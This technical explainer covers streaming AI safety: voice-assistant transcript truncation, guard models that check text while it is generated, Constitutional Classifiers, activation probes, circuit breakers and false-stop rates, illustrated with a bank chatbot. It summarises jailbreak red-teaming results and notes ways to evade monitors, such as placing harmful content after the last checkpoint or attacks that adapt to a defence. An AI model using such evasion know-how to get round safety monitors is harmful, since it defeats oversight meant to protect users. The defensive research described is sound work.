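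When a user interrupts a voice assistant by speaking over it, the server has often generated much more audio than the user has heard, because it generates audio faster than the device plays it. The application has to stop both generation and playback, then correct the conversation history to include only what the user heard.

Suppose the bank's telephone assistant gives an answer that takes five seconds to generate and 20 seconds to play. The caller interrupts after six seconds of audio. Cancelling the generation then saves no computation, because the answer is already complete, but 14 seconds of audio are still waiting to play. If the assistant was going to mention a fee at the twelfth second, the caller has not heard about it. If the record still contains the whole answer, the model will continue the conversation as though she had heard about the fee.

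In OpenAI's interface for live speech, the application sends a truncate event to correct the stored conversation. The event identifies the message and gives the number of milliseconds the caller has heard, such as 6,000 for six seconds. The server cuts the stored audio at that point and deletes the message's text transcript so that the model's context contains no text the caller did not hear. Microsoft documents the same event for its Azure service.

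The correction is only as accurate as the application's measurement of what the caller heard. This is difficult to measure on a telephone line because the audio passes through another company's system. *OpenAI Realtime How to correctly truncate a live streaming conversation on speech*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a method for Twilio, a telephone service provider. The application sends a marker after each piece of audio, and Twilio confirms when it has played that piece. When the caller starts to speak, the application sends OpenAI the elapsed time and tells Twilio to discard the audio it has not yet played. The transcript keeps arriving separately, even for discarded audio, so the bank's log can still contain sentences the caller never heard.

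The truncate event itself may not work as documented. Another forum post, *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*, describes a test of OpenAI's demonstration program. The tester asked for a long answer, interrupted almost at once and found that the transcript contained more than the program had played. The assistant's next reply could then seem disjointed, because it built on sentences the user had not heard. Sending a smaller number of milliseconds made little difference. OpenAI may have changed the interface since then, but a bank can run the same test in a few minutes. For calls in which the assistant has to state a fee or a legal warning, the bank should also store the time of each interruption, so that staff can check whether the caller heard the fee or warning.

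## Guard models that check the text as it is written

A guard model, often a small language model, reads the user's prompt and the chatbot's answer and estimates the probability that the answer is harmful. When the estimate passes a threshold, the application cancels the request and sends no more text. Developers built most guards to judge complete answers, but by the time a streaming chatbot finishes an answer, it has already shown the user all of it. A guard that runs during generation can stop the model earlier, but it has to judge an unfinished answer.

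### Three checking schedules

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a schedule as the list of token positions at which the guard runs. For an answer of T tokens, a guard that checks the finished answer runs once, at position T. A guard that checks every token runs at every position from 1 to T. A guard that checks every sentence runs at the end of each sentence, and also at T if the answer breaks off mid-sentence.

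Suppose the bank's chatbot shows text immediately and begins to give harmful instructions at token 101 of a 300-token answer. If the guard runs only at the end, the customer receives 200 harmful tokens before the first check. If it runs after every sentence and each sentence is 10 tokens long, the first check to include harmful text comes at token 110. A guard that checks every token can react at token 101 if it can detect the harm from a single harmful token.

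Checking more often also takes more computation, because a guard built for complete answers rereads all the text so far at each check. For an answer of 160 tokens in 16 equal sentences, it reads 160 tokens in total if it runs once at the end, 1,360 if it runs after every sentence and 12,880 if it runs after every token. Guards designed for streaming can avoid this rereading by storing their intermediate results, as the chatbot's own model does in its KV cache.

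The "sentences" in this research are often shorter than real ones. Yu and colleagues' software splits the text at commas as well as at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, which gives pieces of about 10 tokens. It makes no exception for decimal numbers, so it would split "6.5%" after the 6.

### Why fragments are hard to judge

Many harmful and harmless answers begin with the same words. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of an answer that starts "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. At the bank, an answer about how criminals copy cards could turn into advice for customers or instructions for thieves. When the guard checks such an opening, the words that would show whether the answer is harmful have not been written yet. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes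 this limit to all guards that run during generation.

Guards trained only on complete answers can also make more mistakes on fragments. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to classify complete answers and then applied it to growing fragments. Its macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to performance on harmful and harmless answers, fell from 92.75 to 78.60. It still flagged 98% of the harmful answers, but it let only 63% of the harmless ones through, down from 93%. Some of this drop is probably due to repeated checks, since a guard that checks every fragment of a harmless answer has many chances to flag it by mistake.

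Yu and colleagues found that a guard trained only on complete answers can also be too slow. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, their version of such a guard flagged 61% of the harmful answers within the first two sentences. After they added fragments to the training data, the figure rose to 89%.

To train a guard on fragments, developers must decide which fragments of a harmful answer to label harmful. If they give every fragment the label of the complete answer, the guard learns to treat openings such as "I" or "The" as harmful.

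### Guards that check every token

Li and colleagues used a simple rule to label the words in FineHarm, their dataset of 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and software then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful and all other words as harmless. The rule is rough, because "kitchen" in a threat involving a kitchen knife gets the same label as "stab". They chose it after two other methods, including asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words, gave worse labels.

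The researchers used the dataset to train the Streaming Content Monitor, which scores each new token for harm. During training, the monitor also scored the complete answer, and the researchers penalised it for rating an answer as harmful without rating any of the answer's tokens as harmful. This penalty links the token scores to whether the complete answer is harmful. In use, the monitor scores only the tokens.

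The monitor stops the answer once it has flagged k tokens, even if they are not consecutive. If k is 4 and it flags tokens 20, 21, 35 and 60, the answer ends at token 60. As the researchers raised k from 1 to 10, precision on harmful answers rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a small k for children's services and a larger one for customer service, where false stops annoy users more.

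With the best k for each model size, the monitor reached a macro F1 above 0.95 and caught harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. Harmful answers in FineHarm are about 416 words long, so a service that shows text immediately would have shown roughly 75 words by then. The test answers came from the same collection as the training answers. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 0.745 for harmful answers on three other test sets, compared with 0.972 on FineHarm.

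*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, an open guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team that has two classifiers on top of one language model. One classifies the user's prompt before the chatbot answers, and the other labels each token of the answer as safe, unsafe or controversial. The surrounding software decides whether to interrupt the conversation.

The Qwen team found where harm begins in a training answer by cutting the answer after each token and having a model write several continuations from that point. Another guard scored the continuations, and the team marked the harm as beginning at the first token after which most of them were unsafe, if a language model acting as a judge agreed. When deployed, Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an answer only after two unsafe tokens in a row. Waiting for the second token takes 20 milliseconds at the bank's speed.

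### Stops that come before the harm

Fang and colleagues tested whether such guards stop at the right place. Human annotators marked the first harmful token in 300 responses, chosen because the harmful part was easy to locate. Both Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor often stopped before that token, and many of their stops came near the beginning of the response. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the guards reacting to single keywords without regard to context. The researchers show the distribution of stopping positions but do not report what share of the stops came too early.

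Stopping an answer early does no damage if the rest would have been harmful. But a guard that reacts to a keyword will also stop harmless answers that contain it, such as a bank's advice on how to recognise card fraud.

Lenin and colleagues found another reason for early stops in their own training data. Of 144,721 harmful answers, 98% were harmful from the first token, so a guard could learn to classify answers from the prompt alone. To test for this, they paired a safe and a harmful answer to the same prompt. A guard trained on the usual data classified both answers correctly in 13.9% of the pairs. They trained it further on 106,043 new answers. About half of these were harmful, and half of the harmful ones began harmlessly. They then averaged the new guard's weights with the old one's. False stops fell by 38%, and the average F1 on six test sets rose from 72.8 to 83.6, 2.6 points above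 the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream.

Their guard also uses a different rule, stopping an answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. The first condition is for very short answers, because a rule that requires a long run of high scores could never stop a two-token answer, even if those tokens were a stolen password.

Fang and colleagues' own guard, NExT-Guard, needs no token labels. It runs an existing guard for complete answers on the text as it arrives. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, splits that guard's internal activations into many separate features. The researchers keep the features that differ most between harmful and harmless answers, typically 32, and NExT-Guard stops the answer when their weighted sum passes a threshold. Probes apply a similar idea to the chatbot model's own activations. NExT-Guard stopped answers close to the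 points that people had marked. Its average F1 on responses was 84.3, against 77.0 for the best guard trained on token labels, but almost all of this lead came from one of three test sets. On another, BeaverTails, it scored 3.4 points lower than that guard. The researchers tested it mainly on models from the Qwen family.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, make early stops the aim. Their guard, StreamGuard, forecasts how harmful the answer is likely to become. To create the training data, they had four language models write four continuations each for a fragment. An existing guard then scored the 16 completed answers between 0 and 1, and the average became the target for that fragment:

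v = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₆) / 16

If 12 of 16 continuations score 1 and the rest score 0, the target is 0.75. The fragment "The" gets a low target because it usually leads to harmless text, while the opening of a bomb recipe gets a high target even before it contains any instructions. Once trained, StreamGuard forecasts the score directly, without generating any continuations.

Kavumba and colleagues compared the two approaches on 813 harmful responses, counting a stop as on time if it came by the end of the sentence in which the harm began. The largest StreamGuard stopped 92.6% on time and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, in its strict setting, stopped 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%, or about 24 more responses. This measure does not penalise stopping too early, so it does not detect the fault that Fang and colleagues describe. In a second test, on harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, StreamGuard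 wrongly stopped 4.5% and Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.6%. On this evidence, forecasting catches somewhat more harm without stopping more harmless answers.

The forecast depends on how the developers build the targets. When Kavumba and colleagues used the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average, 95.1% of the stops were on time, but false stops rose to 6.8%. The forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. With a small Qwen model alone, 85.9% of the stops were on time, compared with 93.8% for a small Llama model. The forecast may be too high if the bank's own model would refuse where these models tend to comply.

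### Checking every sentence

Yu and colleagues argue that a sentence gives the guard enough context to judge while still allowing an early stop. They trained SentGuard, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 62,000 full and partial conversations. For harmful answers, they chose fragments that end just before or just after the first harmful sentence, to teach the guard to change its verdict there. SentGuard labels text "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", and in the main tests both "uncertain" and "unsafe" counted as reasons to stop.

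Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of the harmful answers within two sentences. It flagged 7.41% of the harmless answers at some point, ranging from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF. The researchers' figures for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream average about 70% of harmful answers caught and 9.3% of harmless answers flagged. One of the five test sets is the researchers' own, and SentGuard was trained on the same kind of data. On the other four, the gap in harmful answers caught is smaller, with 91% for SentGuard and 78% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

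The two sentences are counted from the start of the answer, so a high score requires either test answers in which the harm comes early or a guard that predicts harm from the prompt. A high score is little evidence that the guard would catch an answer that turns harmful in its tenth sentence. A false-stop rate of 7.41% would mean about 74 interrupted answers in every 1,000 harmless ones. The bank can probably expect fewer, because its customers ask about cards and mortgages, while the test sets concentrate on dangerous topics.

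Stopping early also saves computation. SentGuard saved an average of 64 tokens per harmful answer on BeaverTails and 451 on WildGuardTest, where the answers are longer.

### Deciding after part of the answer

A company could also run a guard at only a few points in the answer. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the answer a guard needs to see in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and collected 41,944 answers. More than half of the prompts were labeled "malicious", but only 3.66% of the answers were harmful. At least one model gave a harmful answer to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18. A filter that rejects malicious-looking prompts would therefore block mostly safe conversations, which is an argument for letting the model start answering and checking what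 it writes.

The researchers trained five classifiers on complete answers and tested them on fragments. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which shows how well a classifier ranks harmful answers above harmless ones. After 30% of the answer, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their AUPRC on complete answers. The best one, based on Meta's Llama Guard, scored 0.05 with the prompt alone, about 0.78 after 30% of the answer and 0.885 at the end. In the bank's 300-token answer, 30% is 90 tokens, or 1.8 seconds of generation.

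This result does not necessarily contradict the large drop that Li and colleagues found for guards trained on complete answers, because the two studies measured different things. A guard can rank fragments well and still stop too many of them if its threshold suits complete answers. Mishra and colleagues also scored each fragment length separately, whereas false alarms could accumulate over the whole answer in Li and colleagues' test.

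Mishra and colleagues did not run the complete system, in which a guard checks an answer at several points and stops it at the first alarm, so they cannot say how many safe answers it would interrupt or how much harmful text users would see. Even when the best classifier checked complete answers, about a quarter of those it flagged were harmless. The researchers also point out that an attacker who knows where the checkpoints are could get the model to put the harmful part after the last one.

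### How much time the checks add

Checking takes time, and how much of the delay the user notices depends on when the checks run. Yu and colleagues give a formula for each of three schedules. In these formulas, N is the number of tokens in the answer, M is the number of sentences, v is the generation speed in tokens per second, and D is the time one check takes in seconds.

One check at the end: N/v + D

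A pause for a check after every sentence: N/v + M × D

Checks in parallel with generation: N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D, where Δ = max(0, D − N/(M × v))

When the guard runs in parallel, it checks each sentence while the model writes the next. If the check takes longer than the writing, it adds an extra wait, Δ. The model writes nothing during the check of the last sentence, so that check always adds its full duration, D.

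In the tests, an average answer had 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and a check took 36 milliseconds. At 50 tokens a second, the model takes 3.2 seconds to write the answer, or 0.2 seconds per sentence. Pausing for each check adds 16 × 0.036 = 0.576 seconds. Checking each sentence while the model writes the next adds only the final check's 0.036 seconds, because every earlier check ends before the next sentence does. At 500 tokens a second, a sentence takes 0.02 seconds to write, so each of the first 15 parallel checks delays the answer by 0.016 seconds.

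The table also shows when the user sees the first text, assuming that the application holds all text back until the guard has checked it:

| Arrangement | First text, 50 tokens/s | Full answer, 50 tokens/s | First text, 500 tokens/s | Full answer, 500 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 3.236 s | 3.236 s | 0.356 s | 0.356 s |
| Parallel checks | 0.236 s | 3.236 s | 0.056 s | 0.596 s |
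| Pause after every sentence | 0.236 s | 3.776 s | 0.056 s | 0.896 s |

At the bank's speed, parallel checks deliver the full answer as early as a single check at the end, and the customer can start reading three seconds sooner. Above about 278 tokens a second, the model writes 10 tokens in less than 36 milliseconds, and parallel checks deliver the full answer later than a single check would.

Yu and colleagues calculated the delays by replaying recorded answers with an average check time. On a busy service, checks may have to queue. If the bank streams 200 answers at once and each needs five checks a second, the guard must complete 1,000 checks a second, with 36 in progress at any moment.

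A guard that checks every token has to keep up with the model. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for the guards they tested, which fits within the 20 milliseconds between tokens at 50 tokens a second but not the 2 milliseconds at 500. Lenin and colleagues' smaller guard, with 0.8 billion parameters, takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer when it monitors 64 answers at once on an H100 processor.

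### How false stops add up

Every check is another chance to stop a harmless answer by mistake. If each of 16 checks has a 0.5% chance of error and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false stop is

1 − 0.995¹⁶ = 7.7%.

With one check for each of 160 tokens, it would be 55%.

In practice, the checks on an answer are correlated, because each one reads the same prompt and all the text from the previous check, plus one new sentence. If the guard wrongly flags an answer about safe doses of a painkiller at the third sentence, it will probably flag it again at the fourth, while an answer about opening hours may pass every check. The errors are therefore concentrated in fewer answers. With the same 0.5% error rate per check, the share of harmless answers stopped could range from 0.5%, if the same answers fail every check, to 8%, if no answer fails more than one. Requiring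 two flags in a row prevents isolated errors from stopping an answer, but it helps less when the guard misjudges the whole topic.

A company therefore has to run the guard over complete harmless answers and count those with at least one alarm. Yu and colleagues obtained their 7.41% this way. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use the same count to set the threshold. The company collects n harmless answers, chooses the highest share of false stops it will accept, ε, and picks the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

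n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where R is the share of the collected answers that the guard would stop. With 999 answers and a limit of 1%, the guard may stop at most nine of them. With 99 answers, it may not stop any, because the second term alone already equals 1%.

The share of false stops in later traffic then stays within the limit, on average over possible collections of answers, provided that this traffic resembles the collected answers. If the bank's chatbot starts to give mortgage advice, the bank needs to collect new answers. The method limits false stops but cannot make a weak guard detect more harm. In one of Schirmer and colleagues' tests, on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the harmful ones.

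### Holding text back or withdrawing it

An application can hold text back until the guard has approved it, or show it immediately and remove it if the guard later flags it. SentGuard is designed to hold back one sentence at a time in a buffer. At the bank, the customer would see the first words about a quarter of a second later than without a guard, and the rest would follow at normal speed.

How well withdrawal works depends on where the harmful text appears. If the guard runs only at the end of the bank's 300-token answer, the customer has read about 30 tokens when the application withdraws the text. She has not reached any harmful text that begins at token 101, but if it begins with the first word, everything she has read is harmful. She may also have skipped ahead or taken a screenshot. A program that receives the stream may have stored the text or acted on it, and the application cannot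 undo that.

Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* combines checking text before it is shown with withdrawing it afterwards. The application collects the model's output in segments and sends each one to a moderation service before showing it. If the service finds no threat, the application shows the segment. Otherwise, it immediately stops the generation and either revokes the harmful text already on the screen or replaces it with a prepared reply. Withdrawal is still necessary because a later segment can reveal that an earlier one was part of something harmful, as when three harmless-looking steps become dangerous only with a fourth.

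Alibaba Cloud describes two ways to form the segments. The simpler one sends every N characters as a separate batch. With segments of 100 characters, or about 25 tokens, the bank's 300-token answer needs 12 checks, and the customer waits about half a second for the first segment, plus the time for the check. But a harmful sentence can be split across two segments and look harmless in each. The other way uses a sliding window, in which the application sends the latest N characters after every X new ones. If X is 50 and N is 200, most of the text is checked four times, each time with different text around it, but the same answer needs 24 checks.

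Alibaba Cloud offers a faster service for companies that want each check to take less than 100 milliseconds, but it is suitable only for separate batches. The application must send an identifier with every segment so that the service can connect the segments of one answer, and it must mark the last segment.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that even a buffer cannot prevent all exposure, because the guard may approve a sentence that turns out to be harmful once the next one is written. A buffer can give an exact guarantee only for rules that software can check without interpretation, such as a ban on text in the format of a card number. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes such a mechanism, which gives the same result as checking the text in a full buffer. The mechanism does not detect paraphrases, so a card number written out in words could still get through, and a bank that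 uses such a rule also needs a trained guard.

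## Production classifiers, probes on the model's activations, and false stops

Researchers tested most of the guards described so far on public test sets. Anthropic has also measured its own guard models, Constitutional Classifiers, on real traffic to Claude. These classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a bank would need other guards for most of what it wants to block. But the measurements show how often such a guard stops ordinary users and how much computation it needs.

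### The first version

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for Claude's answer. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example conversations for each item, and the researchers train the classifiers on them. If a new kind of misuse appears, they can add an item to the list and generate more examples.

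After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. It stops the stream when this score passes a threshold. One high score is enough to end an answer, so the researchers gradually shift the training from the current score to the highest score so far:

p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s₁, …, s_t)

Here s_t is the score at token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. A classifier that writes its verdict as a word was more accurate, but the researchers kept the token scores because they are simpler to use on a stream.

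Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. On 5,000 conversations from real traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is a difference of 19 conversations, so the true increase could be noticeably higher or lower.

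The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of computation, based on token prices. Most of this came from reading prompts. In the sample, prompts averaged 19,323 tokens, including the earlier conversation, and answers averaged 607.

The researchers also checked whether the stops came early enough. They cut each answer at the token where the score passed the threshold, and a language model judged the text before the cut. That text was already harmful in 117 of 10,000 jailbreak attempts. This calculation assumes that the stream ends as soon as the classifier flags the answer. In an earlier trial, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag, which is about two and a half seconds of text at the bank's speed. A company therefore has to test both the classifier and the whole path from the flag to the user's screen.

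That trial was a paid contest in which about 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype. Nobody found a single method that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a public service. The 0.38% figure comes from a later version, which covered only chemical weapons and which the researchers tested with automated attacks. The strongest evidence of protection and the low refusal rate therefore come from different classifiers.

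### Judging the answer together with its prompt

Some answers make sense only alongside the question. "The second one, for about an hour" could be advice on baking or on something dangerous. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then reads the answer in small batches of tokens as Claude writes it, with the prompt as context.

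The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair, because a larger model read the answers. It was also harder to get past. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one method answered more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts against the older design and two in 226,000 against the new one. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four, so chance could explain part of the improvement.

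### Screening in two stages

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues added a lightweight classifier that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one, which decides whether to stop. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but does not interrupt the user, so the researchers could make that stage very sensitive.

If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share e of the traffic reaches the second stage, the average cost is

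c₁ + e × c₂.

In their system, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, or 43% of what it would take to run the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of this average. Halving the second stage's compute would save 12% of the total, while halving the first stage's would save 38%.

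The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from a newer, more efficient model in the second stage, which alone cut compute to a third.

### Probes

A probe can make the first stage almost free. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A separate guard model has to read the text again and compute its own activations, but a probe uses those the chatbot's model has already produced. In its simplest form, it calculates a weighted sum and turns it into a probability:

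z_t = w · a_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here a_t contains the activations at token t, w contains the weights the probe learned in training, and b is a constant. A z of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a z of 3 gives 95%, and a z of −3 gives 5%. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from all layers into one list because probes that used fewer layers missed more attacks.

For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many. But a probe needs access to the model's activations. A bank that runs its own engine can add one, but a bank that rents a model through an ordinary API has to rely on the provider's.

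A single unusual token can produce a very high score in harmless text. To prevent this from stopping the answer, Cunningham and colleagues average z over a window of 16 tokens during training. Suppose z is −4 throughout a harmless answer but jumps to +12 at one token. Without smoothing, the probability rises from 2% to almost 100%. With smoothing, the average is

(15 × (−4) + 12) / 16 = −3,

which gives a probability of 5%.

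Smoothing also delays real stops. If the answer turns harmful and z goes from −4 to +4 and stays there, the average needs eight tokens to reach 0. At the bank's 50 tokens a second, that is 0.16 seconds. In live use, the researchers replace the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight:

m_t = α × z_t + (1 − α) × m_{t−1}

The constant α lies between 0 and 1. The system then has to store only one number per answer instead of the last 16 scores.

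Harmless openings are a problem for probes, as they are for guards trained on the labels of complete answers. If the same opening appears in a harmful and a harmless exchange, an ordinary training rule pushes the probe towards 50% for it. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token in proportion to e^z, using the smoothed z, so a token with a score of −3 counts about 400 times less than one with a score of +3. The probe then receives almost no penalty for rating the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

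On about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons information, the probe performed almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone or combining two ordinary classifiers.

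### The production system

The final system uses a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its first stage and a Haiku classifier as its second. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system runs the classifier and combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −4, the result is −0.7, so the classifier can outweigh a suspicious score from the probe. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage. If the probe adds no compute, the average compute is 0.055 times that of the second stage alone, about eight times less than the 0.43 of the earlier two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

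They compare four systems. The first row is their own version of the older design with separate classifiers for prompts and answers.

| System | Computation, older design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
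| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The researchers report that the last system uses 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. It uses about 29 times less than the older design. If the older design's overhead was close to the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues estimated, the last system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, in which the system scored exchanges without blocking them. The first version's rate was 0.38%, but the new design probably explains only part of the drop, because the researchers' own copy of the older design refused 0.073% and the studies differ in thresholds and topics. The production system also refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate systems, so its main advantage over them is that it needs less compute.

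Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. None of their methods got the system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. At the older design's rate, testers would have been expected to find between three and four vulnerabilities in the same number of attempts, so the difference could again be due to chance. The researchers warn that no defence is perfectly robust. Experts outside the paid programme found methods that worked on all the questions against the earlier two-stage system, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

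### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has used the findings to deploy such probes in the public versions of Gemini. In the published tests, the probes read only the prompt. They can stop an answer before it starts, but the researchers did not test whether they could stop one partway through.

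Long prompts are hard for probes. If a prompt of 100,000 tokens contains 10 harmful ones, those 10 make up only 0.01% of an average over the prompt. One probe that averaged this way missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead avoids this problem but can cause many more false alarms. One such probe caught every attack in the long prompts but wrongly flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

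The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over every window of 10 tokens and uses the highest of these averages. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Training another type of probe directly on long prompts gave similar accuracy but took 22 times as much compute.

The probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of harmless single questions about security and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about security. This is partly because of how the researchers set the threshold. They counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack, but a false alarm on a security question less than half as much as a missed attack. Security professionals will therefore see more false stops than other users.

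The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model used as a classifier. Combining the two gave the best results, with fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The probe flagged or cleared the clear-cut cases by itself and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the probe cannot block anything without the second stage. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

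### Stops trained into the model

Developers can also change the model so that it fails when it starts to write something harmful. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one way to do this, called representation rerouting.

The method needs two sets of examples, one with harmful text and one with ordinary conversations. The researchers keep a copy of the original model and train a new version by minimising

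c₁ × max(0, cos(r_old, r_new)) + c₂ × ‖r_old − r_new‖.

Here r_old and r_new are the activations of the two versions on the same text. The first term applies to harmful text. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so training pushes the new activations away from those that produced the harmful answer. The second term applies to ordinary text and keeps the new activations close to the old ones. During training, c₁ falls and c₂ rises.

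When the new model begins a harmful answer, its activations shift and it produces a refusal or incoherent text. The shift does not end the generation, so the user could receive a page of nonsense. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a probe that detects the shift, ends the generation and shows an explanation.

Rerouting reduced the average share of harmful requests that the models answered under various attacks from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. Refusals in ordinary conversations rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama. The researchers also tried leaving the model unchanged and stopping it with a probe. At similar rates of false refusal, the better type of probe let through 14.3% of the attacks on Mistral and 6.8% on Llama, compared with 11.2% and 3.1% for rerouting on the same attacks. The attackers did not know about the probe,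 and an attacker who did might do better against it.

These tests covered only single prompts, and both models are small and old. Later results give less reason for confidence in such defences. Kramár and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who knew how a defence worked could get past most existing defences. Sharma and colleagues doubted that methods based on a model's internals could, on their own, match separate classifiers. A company can also update a separate classifier without retraining the chatbot.

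Claude has a different kind of trained stop, which ends the whole conversation. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in its own chat applications, mainly as a precaution in case AI models have welfare. It is meant for rare cases when a user persists with abuse or harmful requests after Claude repeatedly tries to redirect the conversation. Claude can also end a chat when the user asks it to. Anthropic instructed Claude not to end a chat when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

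After Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send new messages in it, but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The stop therefore protects a service much less than suspending the account would. A mistaken stop also inconveniences the user little.

### False stops counted in people

Even a rate of 0.05% produces many false stops on a large service. With 10 million harmless exchanges a day, it produces 5,000, and a rate of 0.38% produces 38,000. If the bank's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day, those rates produce 5 and 38 false stops. If the errors were spread evenly, a person who has 20 exchanges a day would meet a false stop about every 100 days at the lower rate and every 13 days at the higher one.

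The 5,000 is an upper estimate, because the 0.05% includes every exchange that Anthropic's system flagged, and some of those were probably harmful. Even so, harmful exchanges are rare, so false stops can easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 100 people a day seek help with a weapon and the classifier catches 95 of them. If it also makes 5,000 false stops that day, 98% of the people it stops have done nothing wrong. A single stop is therefore poor grounds for closing someone's account.

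The error rate also varies by subject. Sharma and colleagues ran the first version on 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations. Claude refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase they caused in general traffic. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder test written for specialists. A chemistry researcher might therefore find the service nearly unusable while most other customers never notice the classifiers. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones were not good enough at chemistry.

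A company should therefore measure false stops separately for each user group or topic. The harm from a false stop also depends on what the application does after a block, such as whether it sends the request to another model.

### Provoking false stops to deny service

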